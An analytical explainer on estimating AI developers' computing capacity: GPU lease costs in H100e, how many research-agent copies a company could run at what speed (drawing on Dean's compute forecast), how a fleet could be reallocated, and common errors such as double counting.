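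The June version of Anthropic's Colossus lease shows how large the effect can be. Colossus 1 provides about 276,000 H100e, and the other GPUs in the deal would add 240,000 if they are GB200s. In that case, $15 billion a year works out to about $3.30 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.95 Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic in 2024. A bill of $40 billion a year would pay for 2.3 million H100e at $1.95 but only 1.4 million at $3.30.

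### How many AI agents could run at once?

A fleet can also run many copies of a model as agents. A well-known estimate in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). It projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second.

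Dean's more detailed table gives lower figures for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies producing 430 tokens a second each, or 258 million in total. A million copies at 500 words a second would produce almost twice as much, even if each word were a single token. The table is the better starting point because it also gives the hardware and model size.

The company in the forecast has 15 million H100e, and 6% of that is 900,000, or about 1 million. Dean assumed this capacity would come from specialized inference chips designed by the company itself. Each chip would have the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, so the company would need 10,000 of them.

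Dean's calculation for a model with 10 trillion parameters shows how the number of copies trades off against speed. One chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. The parameters take up 5 terabytes and other uses take 1.8, which leaves 11 for the copies' KV caches. A copy working with 20,000 tokens of text needs about 25 gigabytes of cache, so 440 copies fit on the chip. Reading the parameters and caches for each new token limits every copy to 45 tokens a second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies at that speed.

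Alternatively, the company could spread the model across groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall by 93%. A claim about how many agents a company can run should therefore include how fast each agent runs.

The estimate also depends on the type of chip and the size of the model. If the company had to use Nvidia's B200 instead of specialized chips, the same amount of rated computing would have less than half the memory bandwidth, and the company could run about 260,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. Dean also assumed that the best model would shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027. Without that change, the specialized chips would run about 400,000 copies at the same speed, judging by the table's figures for early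 2027.

Longer tasks would reduce the number of copies much further. A chip that could fit 440 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model with 20,000 tokens of text each would fit only 33 with 262,000 tokens each.

So far, Dean's projection of computing power has held up fairly well. It put the leading company's average at 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply an average of about 0.9 million for OpenAI in 2025, and the estimates above imply roughly 3 to 3.5 million in 2026. The assumptions about chips and models are harder to check.

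Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (October 2026) estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once worldwide, or billions with efficient open models. Dean expected the leading company to have 15% to 20% of the world's computing. If that company had the same share of the memory, it could run 300,000 to 2 million research agents on 6% of its memory. Dean's older figures fall within that range, although the two estimates may assume different speeds.

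### How long could the agents keep running?

Dean's 600,000 copies are already a sustained figure. At the end of 2027, the forecast leaves 13% of computing for customers, 35% for experiments, 20% for training runs, 22% for generating training data and 4% for checking models' output. The company could therefore run the copies for months without taking machines from customers.

A surge would take machines from those other uses. If every machine runs agents equally well, the number of copies rises in proportion to the share of the fleet that runs them.

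| Machines that run research agents | Share of the fleet | Copies at 430 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's allocation | 6% | 600,000 |
| The same, plus idle customer machines | about 8% on average | 830,000 |
| The same, plus all customer machines | 19% | 1.9 million |
| The same, plus half the machines for experiments | 23.5% | 2.35 million |
| Whole fleet | 100% | 10 million |

The second row assumes that customer demand follows DeepSeek's daily pattern, which leaves 18% of serving capacity idle on average. The company could use this idle capacity to run extra agents for months, but most of them would run at night. Taking all the machines from customers would more than triple the number of agents. The company might accept that for a few hours in an emergency, but over months it would lose the customers and their revenue.

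Taking machines from experiments avoids that problem but makes each agent less useful. With half the experiment machines and almost four times as many agents, each agent would have only about an eighth as much computing to test its ideas. Similarly, Dean kept the share for research agents at 6% because the company would have plenty of AI researchers but too few machines for their experiments. Running agents on the whole fleet would stop experiments, so it makes sense only for work that needs none, such as searching for a proof or checking a large body of code.

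### Common errors

Mixing number formats can double an estimate. Using the H100's 8-bit speed with an MFU measured against its 16-bit peak would raise the monthly result for one run from 1.2 to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With older chips, the estimate can instead be too low. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, so 1 H100e of such chips does twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100.

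Treating year-end capacity as the year's average causes an error of similar size. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during 2025. If growth was smooth, the average was about 900,000, so multiplying the December figure by 12 months would overstate the year's total by nearly a factor of two. Dividing annual spending by an hourly price gives the average fleet for the year, which understates what the developer could run in December.

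An outsider can also easily count the same machines twice. Estimates of OpenAI's maximum training capacity and maximum serving capacity can't be added together if both are based on all 1.74 million H100e. Similarly, the surge to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP leaves no research machines for experiments or research agents.

Double counting can also happen between companies. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus in mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 1.1 million were available to its own AI developers after the lease to Anthropic. A separate deal gave Google about 280,000 more from October. Counting the whole site for SpaceX and the rented parts for Anthropic and Google would overstate the three companies' combined capacity.

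A one-day maximum can be even more misleading. Suppose OpenAI gave one run all its research machines for three days, and nothing failed. At an MFU of 30%, the run would do 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Multiplying by 30 gives an estimate of 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the month. But if the run went back to a fifth of the machines for the other 27 days, at 90% goodput, it would do about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the month, little more than a quarter of that estimate.
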